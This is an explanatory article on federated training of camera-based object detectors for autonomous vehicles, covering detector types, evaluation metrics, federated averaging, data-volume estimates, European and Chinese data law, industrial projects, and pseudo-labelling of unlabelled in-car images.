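# Federated learning for object detection in autonomous vehicles

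## How an object detector is trained across vehicles

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay in many separate places. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a server. The server combines these weights into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. In driving, the clients are vehicles, companies or national data centres, and the data are mostly camera images. The model is often an object detector, which finds the cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in an image. Although the images stay with the client, the weights can leak some information about them.

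*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), introduced the term "federated learning". The group had phones in mind because they hold many private photos and typed messages, and a model trained on these works better than one trained on substitute data from the web. Google later used the method in its mobile keyboard, and its use in cars came after the work on phones.

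### What a detector produces and how it learns

A camera-based detector takes in an image and returns a list of detected objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Before training, people have to draw the correct boxes on thousands of images and label each one with its class. The training program then runs the detector on a small batch of images, compares its output with the drawn boxes, and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the error. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and one full pass over the data is called an epoch.

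In *FedPylot*, Quéméneur and Cherkaoui (2024) trained a detector called YOLOv7 in a simulated federation of vehicles. Its loss is the sum of three terms, each penalizing a different kind of mistake: naming the wrong class, reporting an object that isn't there or missing one that is, and drawing a badly fitting box. Federation doesn't change this loss. Each client runs the ordinary training program on its own images, so it needs labels for them.

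Detectors come in three main families. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is the best-known one-stage detector, meaning that a single network predicts all the boxes and classes in one pass over the image. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) ran the first version at 45 images per second. It placed boxes less exactly than competing detectors but was less likely to report objects in empty background. One-stage detectors tend to put several boxes on the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

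Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) sped up the classification, which left generating the proposals as the slow part. Its successor, Faster R-CNN, generates them with a small network that slides over the image features and suggests a fixed number of boxes at every position. The classifier reuses the same features. *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a total time of 198 milliseconds per image for this design. Two-stage detectors are usually more accurate but slower than one-stage detectors, and they can require sending more data in federated training. *Real-World Image Datasets for Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports 137 million weights for Faster R-CNN and 62 million for YOLOv3, and every client in that study returned all of its model's weights in every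 round.

The third family uses transformers, networks that relate every part of the image to every other part. The first was DETR, from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). It outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image. For COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it outputs 100, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). During training, an algorithm pairs each drawn box with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch in class and position. The leftover predictions are trained to output "no object". A second box on the same car therefore counts as an error during training, so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

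### Scoring a detector

To decide whether a predicted box is good enough, researchers compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the drawn box:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}$$

If the box drawn around a car is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two overlap by 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as a false alarm and the car counts as missed.

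Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five "car" boxes. In order of confidence, they are two close fits (IoU 0.92 each), a box on a lamp post, the shifted box from above, and a box on empty road. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, three of the five boxes are correct, so precision is 0.60. The detector found three of the four cars, so recall is 0.75.

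Precision and recall both depend on how many of the less confident boxes one keeps. With only the top two, precision rises to 1 and recall drops to 0.5. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by taking the area under the precision-recall curve. In the example, each of the four cars found adds 1/4 to recall. Precision was 1, 1 and 3/4 when the detector found the first, second and third car, and it never found the fourth, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes, and mAP@0.5 is the mAP at the single overlap threshold of 0.5.

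Plain mAP is stricter because it averages over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box passes only the first four, and the two close fits pass the first nine. AP is 0.69 at four thresholds, 0.50 at five and zero at the last, which averages to 0.53, compared with 0.69 at the single threshold of 0.5. The difference matters when reading the literature because papers use "mAP" inconsistently. Luo and colleagues use it for results at the 0.5 threshold alone, whereas Quéméneur and Cherkaoui use it for the average over ten.

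### One round of federated averaging

The basic method, federated averaging or FedAvg, also comes from McMahan and colleagues. It repeats one cycle, the round, until the model stops improving. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, lay out the usual sequence, which for cars looks like this:

1. The server selects the vehicles that will take part. On phones the usual conditions are that the device is idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
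2. The server sends them the current weights and the training program.
3. Each vehicle trains on its own labelled images for a set number of local epochs.
4. Each vehicle returns its new weights, or the difference from the old ones, along with its number of images.
5. The server averages what has arrived. The result is the shared model for the next round.

What the rounds are meant to minimise is a weighted sum of the clients' losses. If client $i$ holds $n_i$ images, all $m$ clients together hold $n$, and $L_i(w)$ is the average loss of the model with weights $w$ on client $i$'s images, the objective is

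$$\min_w \; L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\, L_i(w)$$

This equals the average loss over all $n$ images, just as if they lay in one place. The averaging rule uses the same shares. Where $w_i^t$ stands for the weights that client $i$ returns in round $t$, the next shared model is

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i^{t}$$

Consider three cars with 1,000, 500 and 100 images and a model with a single weight, which starts the round at 0.50.

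| Car | Images | Share of all images | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.6250 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| B | 500 | 0.3125 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| C | 100 | 0.0625 | 1.20 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1 | | 0.575 |

The new shared weight is 0.575. Training a real detector repeats this calculation for tens of millions of weights. Car C's weight changed the most but had little effect on the result, because the average is weighted by number of images; a plain average of the three would have given 0.73. If C is the only car that has driven in snow, the only update that reflects snow counts for just one sixteenth of the average. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives every vehicle equal weight in its objective, but the averaging step in its algorithm weights vehicles by amount of data.

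The shares must add up to one, but published formulas often don't ensure this. If car B loses its connection, the server should divide by the 1,100 images of the two remaining cars, which gives 0.65. Dividing by 1,600 would instead give 0.45, which is below the starting value even though both cars had raised the weight.

In FedAvg, every client begins the round from the same shared model, because averaging the weights of networks that started differently can give a bad network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either of them.

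The amount of local training is the main setting to choose. If each client took a single step using all its data, the average would exactly match the step that centralized training (training on all the data in one place) would take, but training would require a very large number of rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds when clients took many local steps. With many local steps, however, the match is no longer exact, and where clients hold different kinds of data (non-IID data), their models diverge from one another as they train, an effect known as client drift. Clients also take different numbers of steps. With five local epochs and batches of 32 images, car A takes about 156 steps per round and car C about 16.

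Quéméneur and Cherkaoui used the same two settings for 30 rounds. They started from weights pretrained on COCO, and after each round the server tested the shared model on labelled images of its own. They simulated the vehicles with computers in a cluster, each with a data-centre graphics card.

### Training, inference and cooperative perception

Inference happens on the road, when a finished detector processes each camera frame and passes its boxes to the rest of the driving software. It needs no server and no other car. Training and inference can run separately on the same vehicle. In the phone systems that Avent and colleagues describe, the models sent out during training are temporary and don't make predictions for the user. A model goes into use only after separate testing, and its release is gradual, because a badly chosen training setting can produce a model that predicts badly, which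 matters much more in a car than on a phone.

In cooperative perception, cars and roadside units tell each other by radio what they are currently sensing, so one car can learn of a pedestrian hidden from its cameras behind a bus. The messages contain sensor data, or features or detections computed from it, and describe a scene that will soon change. In federated learning, each client instead sends model weights, which do not describe a particular scene or affect the current drive.

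The literature often conflates federated learning with cooperative perception. *On the Federated Learning Framework for Cooperative Perception* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents its method as one for cooperative perception, but the network it trains takes images only from the client's own cameras, and the clients share only model updates, so the method is federated training of single-vehicle perception. A federation could in principle also train a model for cooperative perception, but federated training does not by itself make perception cooperative.

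Federated learning without a server can also be confused with cooperative perception. In the variant that Chellapandi and colleagues call decentralized, each vehicle sends its weights by radio directly to its neighbours and averages what it receives. Cooperative perception may use the same radio link, but here the vehicles are still exchanging weights to train a model.

### Cross-device and cross-silo federation

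Federated learning across a million cars is usually called cross-device, and across two data centres it is called cross-silo. The two settings can use the same formula but differ in most other ways. In the cross-device setting, as Avent and colleagues define it, the clients are phones or other small machines, possibly billions of them. Only a fraction are reachable at any time, and 5% or more of those in a round are expected to drop out before it ends. Most clients will take part only once, so the method cannot rely on anything a client stored in an earlier round. Training a typical phone model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, over one to ten days. Cross-silo clients are organisations or data centres. There are usually between 2 and 100, they are nearly always online, and the server can address each one individually.

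*Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) lists vehicles as an example of cross-device clients, and this description fits customers' cars. However, experiments often don't match the cross-device setting. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui used five clients in one set of tests and ten in the other. All the clients took part in every round, and in the better-performing versions each kept some of its optimizer's internal state between rounds. These are cross-silo conditions, so good results under them are weak evidence about a large fleet whose cars join and leave during training.

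The clearest industrial case is the cross-silo federation described in NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, a company post from October 2024. It has two clients, the minimum for such a federation according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). The clients run on separate training systems with data from different countries, and the server runs in a commercial cloud in Japan. By the time of the post, the platform had been in production for over a year and had produced a dozen models, including one that detects traffic lights, signs and crosswalks. The server takes an update from one client at a time instead of using FedAvg, so the model passes back and forth between the two. NVIDIA calls this round-robin or cyclic weight transfer.

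Federated Fleet Learning is a Swedish cross-device project in which the driving-software company Zenseact, Volvo Cars and the research centre AI Sweden set out to train models on cars' own computers. It began in January 2023 and was scheduled to end in the first half of 2026. The descriptions by its funder, Vinnova (*Federated Fleet Learning*), and by AI Sweden (*Federated Fleet Learning*) give the project's aims but no results.

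### The datasets and the first vehicle studies

Most researchers don't have a fleet of vehicles, so they divide a public driving dataset among simulated clients. They often use the same few datasets. KITTI, from 2012, was recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. Its two-dimensional detection set has 7,481 labelled images, with little variety in weather or light. BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 100,000 driving videos from the United States, with one labelled frame from each and tags for weather and time of day. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses BDD100K, KITTI and nuScenes.

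nuScenes (2019) has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, filmed with six cameras that cover the full circle around the car. Its extension nuImages is for two-dimensional detection and has about 84,000 labelled images in 23 classes, including scenes in rain, in snow and at night. The newest of the group is the Zenseact Open Dataset, which Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, collected over two years. Its main part has 100,000 labelled images from 14 European countries, with faces and number plates anonymised.

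The choice of dataset limits what an experiment can test. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui found KITTI too uniform to divide naturally, so they assigned its images at random to five clients, which all had similar data as a result. They could divide nuImages by city and month, which better reflects how data differs between real cars.

Federated object detection began with fixed cameras. Luo and colleagues, who believed their implementation was the first, used 956 images from 26 street cameras, with labels for objects such as baskets, cartons and gas tanks. *FedVision* (2020) describes a commercial platform, running since May 2019, on which three large companies trained YOLOv3 to warn of safety hazards. There was still very little work on vehicles. *Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Elbir, Soner and Coleri, 2020) called the field "still in its infancy" and cited only two relevant studies, one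 on transmission delays and another that tested its method on handwritten digits and Belgian traffic signs.

Work on federated detection from the car's point of view began in 2021. Jallepalli, Ravikumar and colleagues, in *Federated Learning for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), built a prototype that reached a mean average precision of 68% on KITTI. Rjoub, Wahab and colleagues, in *Improving Autonomous Vehicles Safety in Snow Weather Using Federated YOLO CNN Learning* (2021), trained YOLO on Canadian winter driving and reported better results than a centralized model. This is odd, because federated training normally tries to match the results of training on all the images in one place. In 2024, Quéméneur and Cherkaoui cited sixteen papers on federated detection for vehicles. In one of them, the AutoFed project, the clients trained on NVIDIA Jetson TX2 boards, small computers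 that a vehicle could carry.

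## Deciding whether to keep driving data local

Federated training is more complicated than ordinary training, so a company needs a reason to choose it. Papers and company announcements usually give one or more of four reasons: the privacy of people in and around the car, legal limits on sending data abroad, the volume of sensor data, and manufacturers' unwillingness to show their recordings to competitors. These reasons don't all lead to the same design. A law that keeps images inside a country may justify federated training between data centres in different countries, but it doesn't require anyone to train a model inside a customer's car.

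### Where the figure of 20 to 40 terabytes comes from

The volume argument usually starts with a figure like the one in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, which says an autonomous vehicle can produce 20 to 40 terabytes (TB) of sensor data a day. It cites *HydraSpace*, a 2020 paper by Wang, Liu and Shi on storing data in vehicles, which took the figure from an article in the trade magazine Auto Tech Review. *HydraSpace* did not measure it, and its experiments used an indoor test platform with six cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Neither paper says how many hours of driving count as a day.

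The sensor rates printed beside the figure don't add up to it either. Both papers give 20 to 60 megabits per second for cameras and 10 to 70 for lidar. At the top of those ranges, six cameras and one lidar would produce 4.6 TB in 24 hours. Gardner Web's *Intel on the Numbers of Autonomy* quotes Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, giving the same numbers in 2016, but in megabytes. The unit later changed to megabits, but the total stayed the same. A byte is eight bits, so in Krzanich's units the same seven sensors would produce 37 TB.

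Krzanich's own total was only 4 TB a day. Intel's *For Self-Driving Cars, There's Big Meaning Behind One Big Number* (2017) bases this estimate on about an hour and a half of driving, the time a typical person spends in a car each day. At that rate, 20 TB would take 7.5 hours of driving and 40 TB 15 hours. The larger figure therefore makes sense for a test car or robotaxi that drives most of the day and records everything. *Storage Almost Full* (Amend, 2018), which relies heavily on an interview with the storage company Dell EMC, gives 30 TB a day for a test vehicle. The article calls this 3,000 times Twitter's daily 100 gigabytes (GB), though it is 300 times.

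In *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) measured the data from one research car, a Lincoln sedan with seven cameras and three lidars, on country roads, in a city and on a highway. The sensors produced 166.9 MB per second, which is 0.6 TB per hour, or 14.4 TB over 24 hours of continuous recording. Wang, He and Shi (2025) repeat the daily figure as 14 TB in *AVS*, also assuming continuous recording. About half of the data comes from the lidars, which a camera-based detector doesn't use. The cameras recorded five uncompressed frames per second, so a higher frame rate would raise the total and compression would lower it.

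Private cars are driven much less than test cars. *The Driven Hour*, a white paper for the network company Cisco (Obstfeld and Grayson, 2019), puts the average American commuter's driving at 54 minutes per working day. It notes that Intel's 4 TB figure was for research vehicles and that most of the data never leaves the car. Its own estimate for a commuter car is about 8 GB a day. Other estimates are far higher. Siemens puts highly automated cars at about 19 TB an hour, and a Hyundai director told Amend that the company's autonomous cars generate 10 GB every second.

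| Source | Figure as given | What it counts | Per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstfeld and Grayson | 8 GB a day | Estimate for a commuter car, 54 minutes of driving | 9 GB |
| Wang and colleagues, on the Lincoln | 14.4 TB a day | Measured sensor output, extended to 24 hours | 0.6 TB |
| Intel | 4 TB a day | Estimate for 1.5 hours of driving | 2.7 TB |
| Siemens | 19 TB an hour | Estimated output of all sensors | 19 TB |
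| Hyundai, in Amend | 10 GB a second | Company statement about its autonomous cars | 36 TB |
| *HydraSpace* | 20–40 TB a day | Trade-magazine figure, hours not given | Unknown |

Even at the lower sensor figures, a vehicle produces too much data to upload in full over a mobile network. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* cites an estimate that fast 5G may deliver only about 4 megabits per second to each vehicle. At that speed, one hour of raw images from the Lincoln's cameras would take almost a week to upload. But training a detector doesn't require all of those images. A thousand selected images of one megabyte each would take 33 minutes to upload, and federated training also uses the network, since it sends the model in both directions in every round. John Hayes, head of the self-driving start-up Ghost Locomotion, told Blocks & Files that counting terabytes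 at the sensor isn't practical, and compared it to saying that a phone camera generates half a gigabyte per second.

Development fleets can avoid the network. When a test car returns to its depot, staff can remove the drives and carry them to the data centre, as Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Data Storage* describes. Data volume is therefore a good reason not to upload everything, but a weak reason to choose federated training over uploading a selection.

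### What European privacy law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how it applies to cars in *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). Much of what a car records is personal data, including camera images of passers-by, and even wear on the car's parts if someone can link it to the driver through the vehicle identification number.

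The guidelines also cover data that a company processes inside the vehicle, so the GDPR still applies to images that stay in the car. Training on them counts as processing and needs a legal basis. Local training does, however, reduce the number of places where the images exist and the number of people who could look at them.

A second law, the ePrivacy directive, applies. The EDPB treats a connected car as "terminal equipment", like a smartphone. Anyone who stores information on it or reads information from it needs the user's prior consent, whether or not the information is personal. The directive exempts transmitting a communication and what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. Navigation can qualify for the second exemption, but improving a manufacturer's detector is hard to fit under either. In a federation of private cars, the server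 places a model on the car and later collects an update from it, so both steps appear to need consent even if the update contains no personal data.

A driver can't consent on behalf of passers-by, so the company needs another legal basis for using their data, most plausibly "legitimate interest". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test for AI models. First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to reach the same end. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data.

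The necessity step may provide the best legal argument for federated training. If federated training is nearly as accurate as centralized training, a company that gathers all its raw images in one place will have to explain why it needs to. The same step can also count against federated training, since a regulator could ask why blurred or synthetic images wouldn't have been enough.

### Whether a model update is personal data

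In the same opinion, the EDPB concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that national regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about the people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

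The opinion covers trained models, not federated updates specifically, but its test seems harder for a single car's update to pass. A finished model mixes data from many cars, while one car's update may reflect a few hundred recent images from one household's trips. The update also comes from a known car unless the system hides the sender, and under some conditions an attacker can reconstruct training images from it. A careful company would treat such updates as personal data until it has evidence that they are not. An update from a data centre that trained on millions of images is more likely to qualify as anonymous, but the company still has to document why.

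Whether the finished model is anonymous also affects what happens if some of the training was unlawful. If it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect its use. If the model still contains personal data and a different company deploys it, regulators should consider whether that company checked how the model was made. Each company in a federation therefore has a reason to ask how the others collected their images, although it will never see them.

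These are the regulators' interpretations, and courts can disagree with them. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A company should therefore check the wording in force when it decides.

### Moving data across borders

The GDPR restricts exports of personal data but doesn't forbid them, although papers on federated learning often describe it as a barrier. A company can send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, as it did for Japan in 2019, or use safeguards such as standard contract terms. Many European companies can therefore train centrally abroad if they complete the paperwork and accept the risk.

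China has stricter rules for images from cars. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, offers several routes for sending personal information abroad, mainly a government security assessment, a certification or a standard contract. A separate 2021 regulation on automotive data, from the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies, classifies video and images from outside the car as "important data" if they show faces or number plates. Companies must store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. In 2024 the government exempted smaller transfers of personal information from the export procedures, but it kept the assessment for important data.

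The automotive regulation also favours processing inside the vehicle. A company that can't get consent from the people its cameras film must anonymise the images before sending them out of the car, for example by masking faces.

Keeping the images in a Chinese data centre meets the storage rule but doesn't settle whether weights trained on them may leave the country. The personal information law exempts anonymised information, which raises the same question as in Europe. The category of important data is wider, because it covers possible harm to national security or the public interest as well as to individuals. A company that showed no face could be recovered from an update might therefore still need the regulator to decide whether the update is important data.

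### Rivalry between manufacturers

Companies also keep driving data to themselves because it is valuable. In Amend's article, Dell EMC's Varun Chhabra calls it "the crown jewels". *DART*, a project description from the Swedish state research institute RISE, describes much of the data as sensitive, proprietary or safety-critical, and therefore difficult to share.

Federated learning lets competitors train a common model without exchanging recordings, but they all share the benefit. The company with the most data contributes the most and probably gains the least. The partners also have to agree on object classes and labelling rules, and to trust updates that they can't check against the images. There is little evidence that carmakers will accept these terms. Neither NVIDIA's platform nor the Swedish projects bring competing manufacturers together. The platform is used for NVIDIA's own models,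 and the Swedish projects combine one driving-software company with research institutes and technology suppliers.

### Simpler alternatives, and what fleets do

The most established alternative is to upload only part of the data. Software in the car keeps what looks useful and discards the rest. The storage system in *AVS* computes a 64-bit code for each camera frame and drops the frame if its code nearly matches an earlier one, which removes many near-copies when a car is waiting at a traffic light. For lidar, it keeps one point per 20-centimetre cell, which reduced the stored data to about 24% of its original size without making the car's position estimates worse. *HydraSpace* saved 88.6% of the storage space with compression alone. In a small test, detection precision was 98% on the original picture and 95% and 97% on two compressed versions.

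Company statements from 2018 suggest that manufacturers were already choosing whether to store all their driving data or only some of it. Hyundai told Amend that it kept only "essential" data and uploaded some of that to the cloud. Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute saw no need to keep it all "because most driving is quite boring". The supplier Aptiv stored about 2 TB a day and described the rest of the industry as saving everything just in case. General Motors was building systems to collect and process data from its self-driving cars, and had spent $288 million on two data centres that also served the rest of the company. In a 2021 conference talk, Tesla's Andrej Karpathy described a more selective system, in which 221 triggers picked out short clips from customers' cars for central training. None of these companies described training on the cars. The statements are old, but they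 show that large fleets had a working alternative to federated learning.

A company can also blur faces and number plates before it pools the images, as Zenseact did for its open dataset. Engineers can then label the images and look at the detector's mistakes, which is difficult when the images stay in the cars. The EDPB also includes making people less identifiable before training in its list of evidence for a model's anonymity. However, the blurring software will miss some faces, and a blurred person leaving a particular house at a particular time may still be identifiable.

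Regional training means training a separate model for each country or legal area. It needs no exchange between regions, but each model learns from less data and may need its own approval. A one-time handover is a middle option, in which a company trains a model in one country, sends the weights to another and finishes the training there. This avoids repeated rounds, but the exported weights raise the same legal questions as an update.

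Synthetic images come from a simulator or an image generator. They can show rare or dangerous scenes, and a simulator can supply the correct bounding boxes automatically. But they differ from real camera images, so a company still needs real data to check that the detector works on the road. If the generator was trained on real street scenes, it also raises the same privacy questions.

### NVIDIA's cross-border platform

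NVIDIA built its federated platform to avoid moving driving data between countries. The reasons it gives include China's personal information law, the GDPR and the cost of copying large amounts of sensor data across borders. It also wanted to avoid a separate model for every country, because dozens of models would require many more regulatory approvals. These details come from a description on NVIDIA's *NVFLARE* page dated 24 October 2024, so they are two years old.

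The model passes back and forth between the two data centres through a server in Amazon's cloud in Japan. A second server in Hong Kong is for development and testing. NVIDIA chose passing the model in a cycle over averaging to avoid conflicts between the two clients' updates. The company holds a patent on the method, and a staff profile of its inventor, NVIDIA's Allen Shen, says it has become a standard way of releasing the company's driving models.

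Much of the work was ordinary IT. Many teams already used the local training system, so the engineers left it in place and added a connection that passes weights to the federated client. One client is in a private cloud that another organisation manages, where every configuration change needed several approvals. NVIDIA therefore put the server in a public cloud and sent the traffic through the port that secure websites use. The engineers also found that a 200-megabyte model grew much larger in transit because the software converted it to another format and back, so they removed the conversion.

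The most serious fault took longer to find. Training runs last days or weeks, and occasionally a client's job stopped for no visible reason while the server waited for it indefinitely. The engineers found network outages of 5 to 10 minutes in the logs, and the failures stopped after they added a way to resume training after an outage. The clients were data centres with permanent connections, and a car loses its connection far more often.

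Within a year, the platform's users grew from 2 data scientists to about 30. Besides the detector for traffic lights and signs, the dozen or so released models include ones that:

- recognise whether another vehicle's lights are on or its doors are open
- find the path for the car to follow
- detect obstacles from radar data
- track objects and predict their movement
- detect barriers in car parks, such as height-limit poles

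NVIDIA reports that most of the federated models match or exceed the metrics of models trained locally, but gives no numbers. In its one example, the model trained only in the United States recognised a road sign as a whole, while the federated model also identified the separate labels "80" and "12" on it. NVIDIA compares the federated models with models trained on one country's data, so any improvement may come simply from having more data. The comparison doesn't show how federated training would compare with centralized training on all the data. NVIDIA also concedes that a global model may not improve the overall metrics much, and expects the gain mainly in uncommon situations.

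Because the clients are data centres, the recordings leave the cars before federated training begins. A pedestrian's image still ends up in a company's data store, although that store is in the right country. The platform is good evidence that two data centres can train production models across a border, but it provides no evidence about training on vehicles, even though a 2025 NVIDIA slide lists autonomous cars beside phones as typical cross-device clients.

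### DREAM and DART

Two ongoing Swedish projects involving Zenseact and RISE aim to bring federated training closer to the vehicle. The larger, RISE's *DREAM*, has a budget of 15.8 million kronor over 24 months. Its other partners are AI Sweden and Scaleout, which makes federated-learning software. The partners plan to record a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles, share it first within the project and eventually publish it. They are also studying how to compress updates and how to train mainly on unlabeled images. The only result listed so far is a report from the third month that defines the use cases.

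DART is much smaller. Its funder, Vinnova, lists a grant of 999,763 kronor for the second phase, which runs from June 2026 to June 2027 (*DART2*, 2026). RISE and Zenseact are working with the team behind NVIDIA FLARE, the open-source software on which the cross-border platform runs. They will test training without labels and knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate the outputs of another. Although the project refers to vehicle fleets, the planned experiments are cross-silo, so they will not show whether training works on the cars themselves.

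### A short decision procedure

1. Write down what may not move, from where to where, and which law, contract or business decision prevents it. If the only problem is that there is too much data, start by selecting and compressing it.
2. Choose the clients to match. If images may not leave a country, the clients are national data centres. If they may not leave a company, the clients are companies. Cars need to be the clients only if the images may not leave the car, or if the company has decided that they should not.
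3. Name the simpler option that came closest and say why it failed. For a border problem this is usually a separate model for each region or a single handover of weights. For a privacy problem it is usually a selection of blurred clips.
4. Check that the updates may go to the place where the server is. If the restriction covers them too, moving the training to the data doesn't solve the problem.

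## Getting labels for images that stay in the car

Training needs labelled images, but nobody at the company can draw boxes on an image that never leaves the car, and few drivers would do the work themselves. Most experiments avoid this problem because the public datasets they use already have labels. Others assume that each car has at least a few labelled images. In *Cross-domain Federated Object Detection* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022), the server has a large labelled dataset and every client has a small one.

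A fleet of customers' cars would more likely have labels on the server and none in the cars. *FedUDG* (2026) also describes a mixed setting, in which some clients have fully labeled data and the others have no labels. That could fit a company that labels recordings from its own test cars but can't see recordings from its customers' cars.

### Where the labels can come from

The usual remedy is to let a detector label the images itself. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels, and a car could produce them as follows:

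1. The server trains a detector on its own labelled images and sends it to the car, which makes two copies, a teacher and a student.
2. The teacher processes a lightly altered version of an unlabelled image, for example a flipped one, and returns boxes with confidence scores.
3. The program keeps the boxes whose scores reach a threshold, such as 0.7.
4. The student trains on a more heavily altered version of the same image, with changed colours or blanked-out patches, and treats the remaining boxes as correct.
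5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, often by an exponential moving average (EMA), such as 0.999 times the old teacher plus 0.001 times the student.

*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) gives the loss for ordinary centralized training. With $m$ labelled and $l$ unlabelled images, it is, in slightly simplified notation,

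$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(x_i, y_i) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}[s_j \ge \delta]\; \ell(\tilde{x}_j, \hat{y}_j)$$

Here $y_i$ is a label drawn by a person, $\hat{y}_j$ is a pseudo-label with score $s_j$, $\tilde{x}_j$ is the altered image, $\delta$ is the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the pseudo-labels. When only the server has human-drawn labels, it can compute only the first sum, and the cars can compute only the second. Training therefore alternates between the two sums, so the correct labels can't balance the pseudo-labels at every step.

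A high score shows that the teacher is confident about the class, but the box may still fit badly. Soft Teacher, a widely used method described in *LEDetection* (2023), therefore checks the position separately. It shifts each box slightly several times and tests whether the detector moves it back to the same place each time.

The teacher can also be larger than the model that drives, because labelling can wait until the car is parked, while a driving detector has to keep up with the camera. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) uses Grounding DINO, a large model that finds objects named in a text prompt. It refines the model's scores using some labelled images and picks the threshold that best balances precision and recall. In one run on COCO, a Faster R-CNN trained on 10% of the labels plus these pseudo-labels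 matched one trained on all the labels. COCO contains everyday photographs, so the result may not hold for a wet road at night, and the car's computer would need enough memory for the larger model.

Other sensors and later frames can supply evidence that a single image lacks. If the camera detector reports a car and the lidar finds a car-sized object in the same place, the label is more trustworthy. A pedestrian who is hard to recognise at 60 metres is easy to recognise at 10, and a tracking program can carry the label back to the earlier frames. These checks work less well in conditions that affect all the sensors, such as heavy snow.

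Self-supervised pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. It trains the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, on a task that needs no labels, such as producing similar features for two altered versions of one image. The backbone doesn't output bounding boxes, so the rest of the detector still has to learn from labelled images.

### How a wrong label reinforces itself

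Suppose the teacher mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a bus for a real pedestrian, with a score of 0.8. The score passes a threshold of 0.7, so the box becomes a pseudo-label. If the student gives the same spot a score of 0.6, its classification loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Training raises the score to 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.11, but the loss against the correct answer, "no pedestrian", rises from 0.92 to 2.30. The car doesn't have the correct answer, so it records a falling loss while the detector gets worse. The teacher then follows the student and becomes more confident in the same mistake.

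Missed objects have a similar effect, because the student learns to treat anything without a box as background. Suppose a vehicle's images contain 100 cars and 10 trucks. The teacher has seen few trucks and gives them lower scores, so 80 cars but only 3 trucks pass the threshold. The student gets about 27 labelled cars for every labelled truck instead of 10, and it learns to treat the other 7 trucks as background. Its recall for trucks falls, and even fewer of them pass the next time. A lower threshold for trucks would help, but choosing it well requires labelled trucks from similar conditions.

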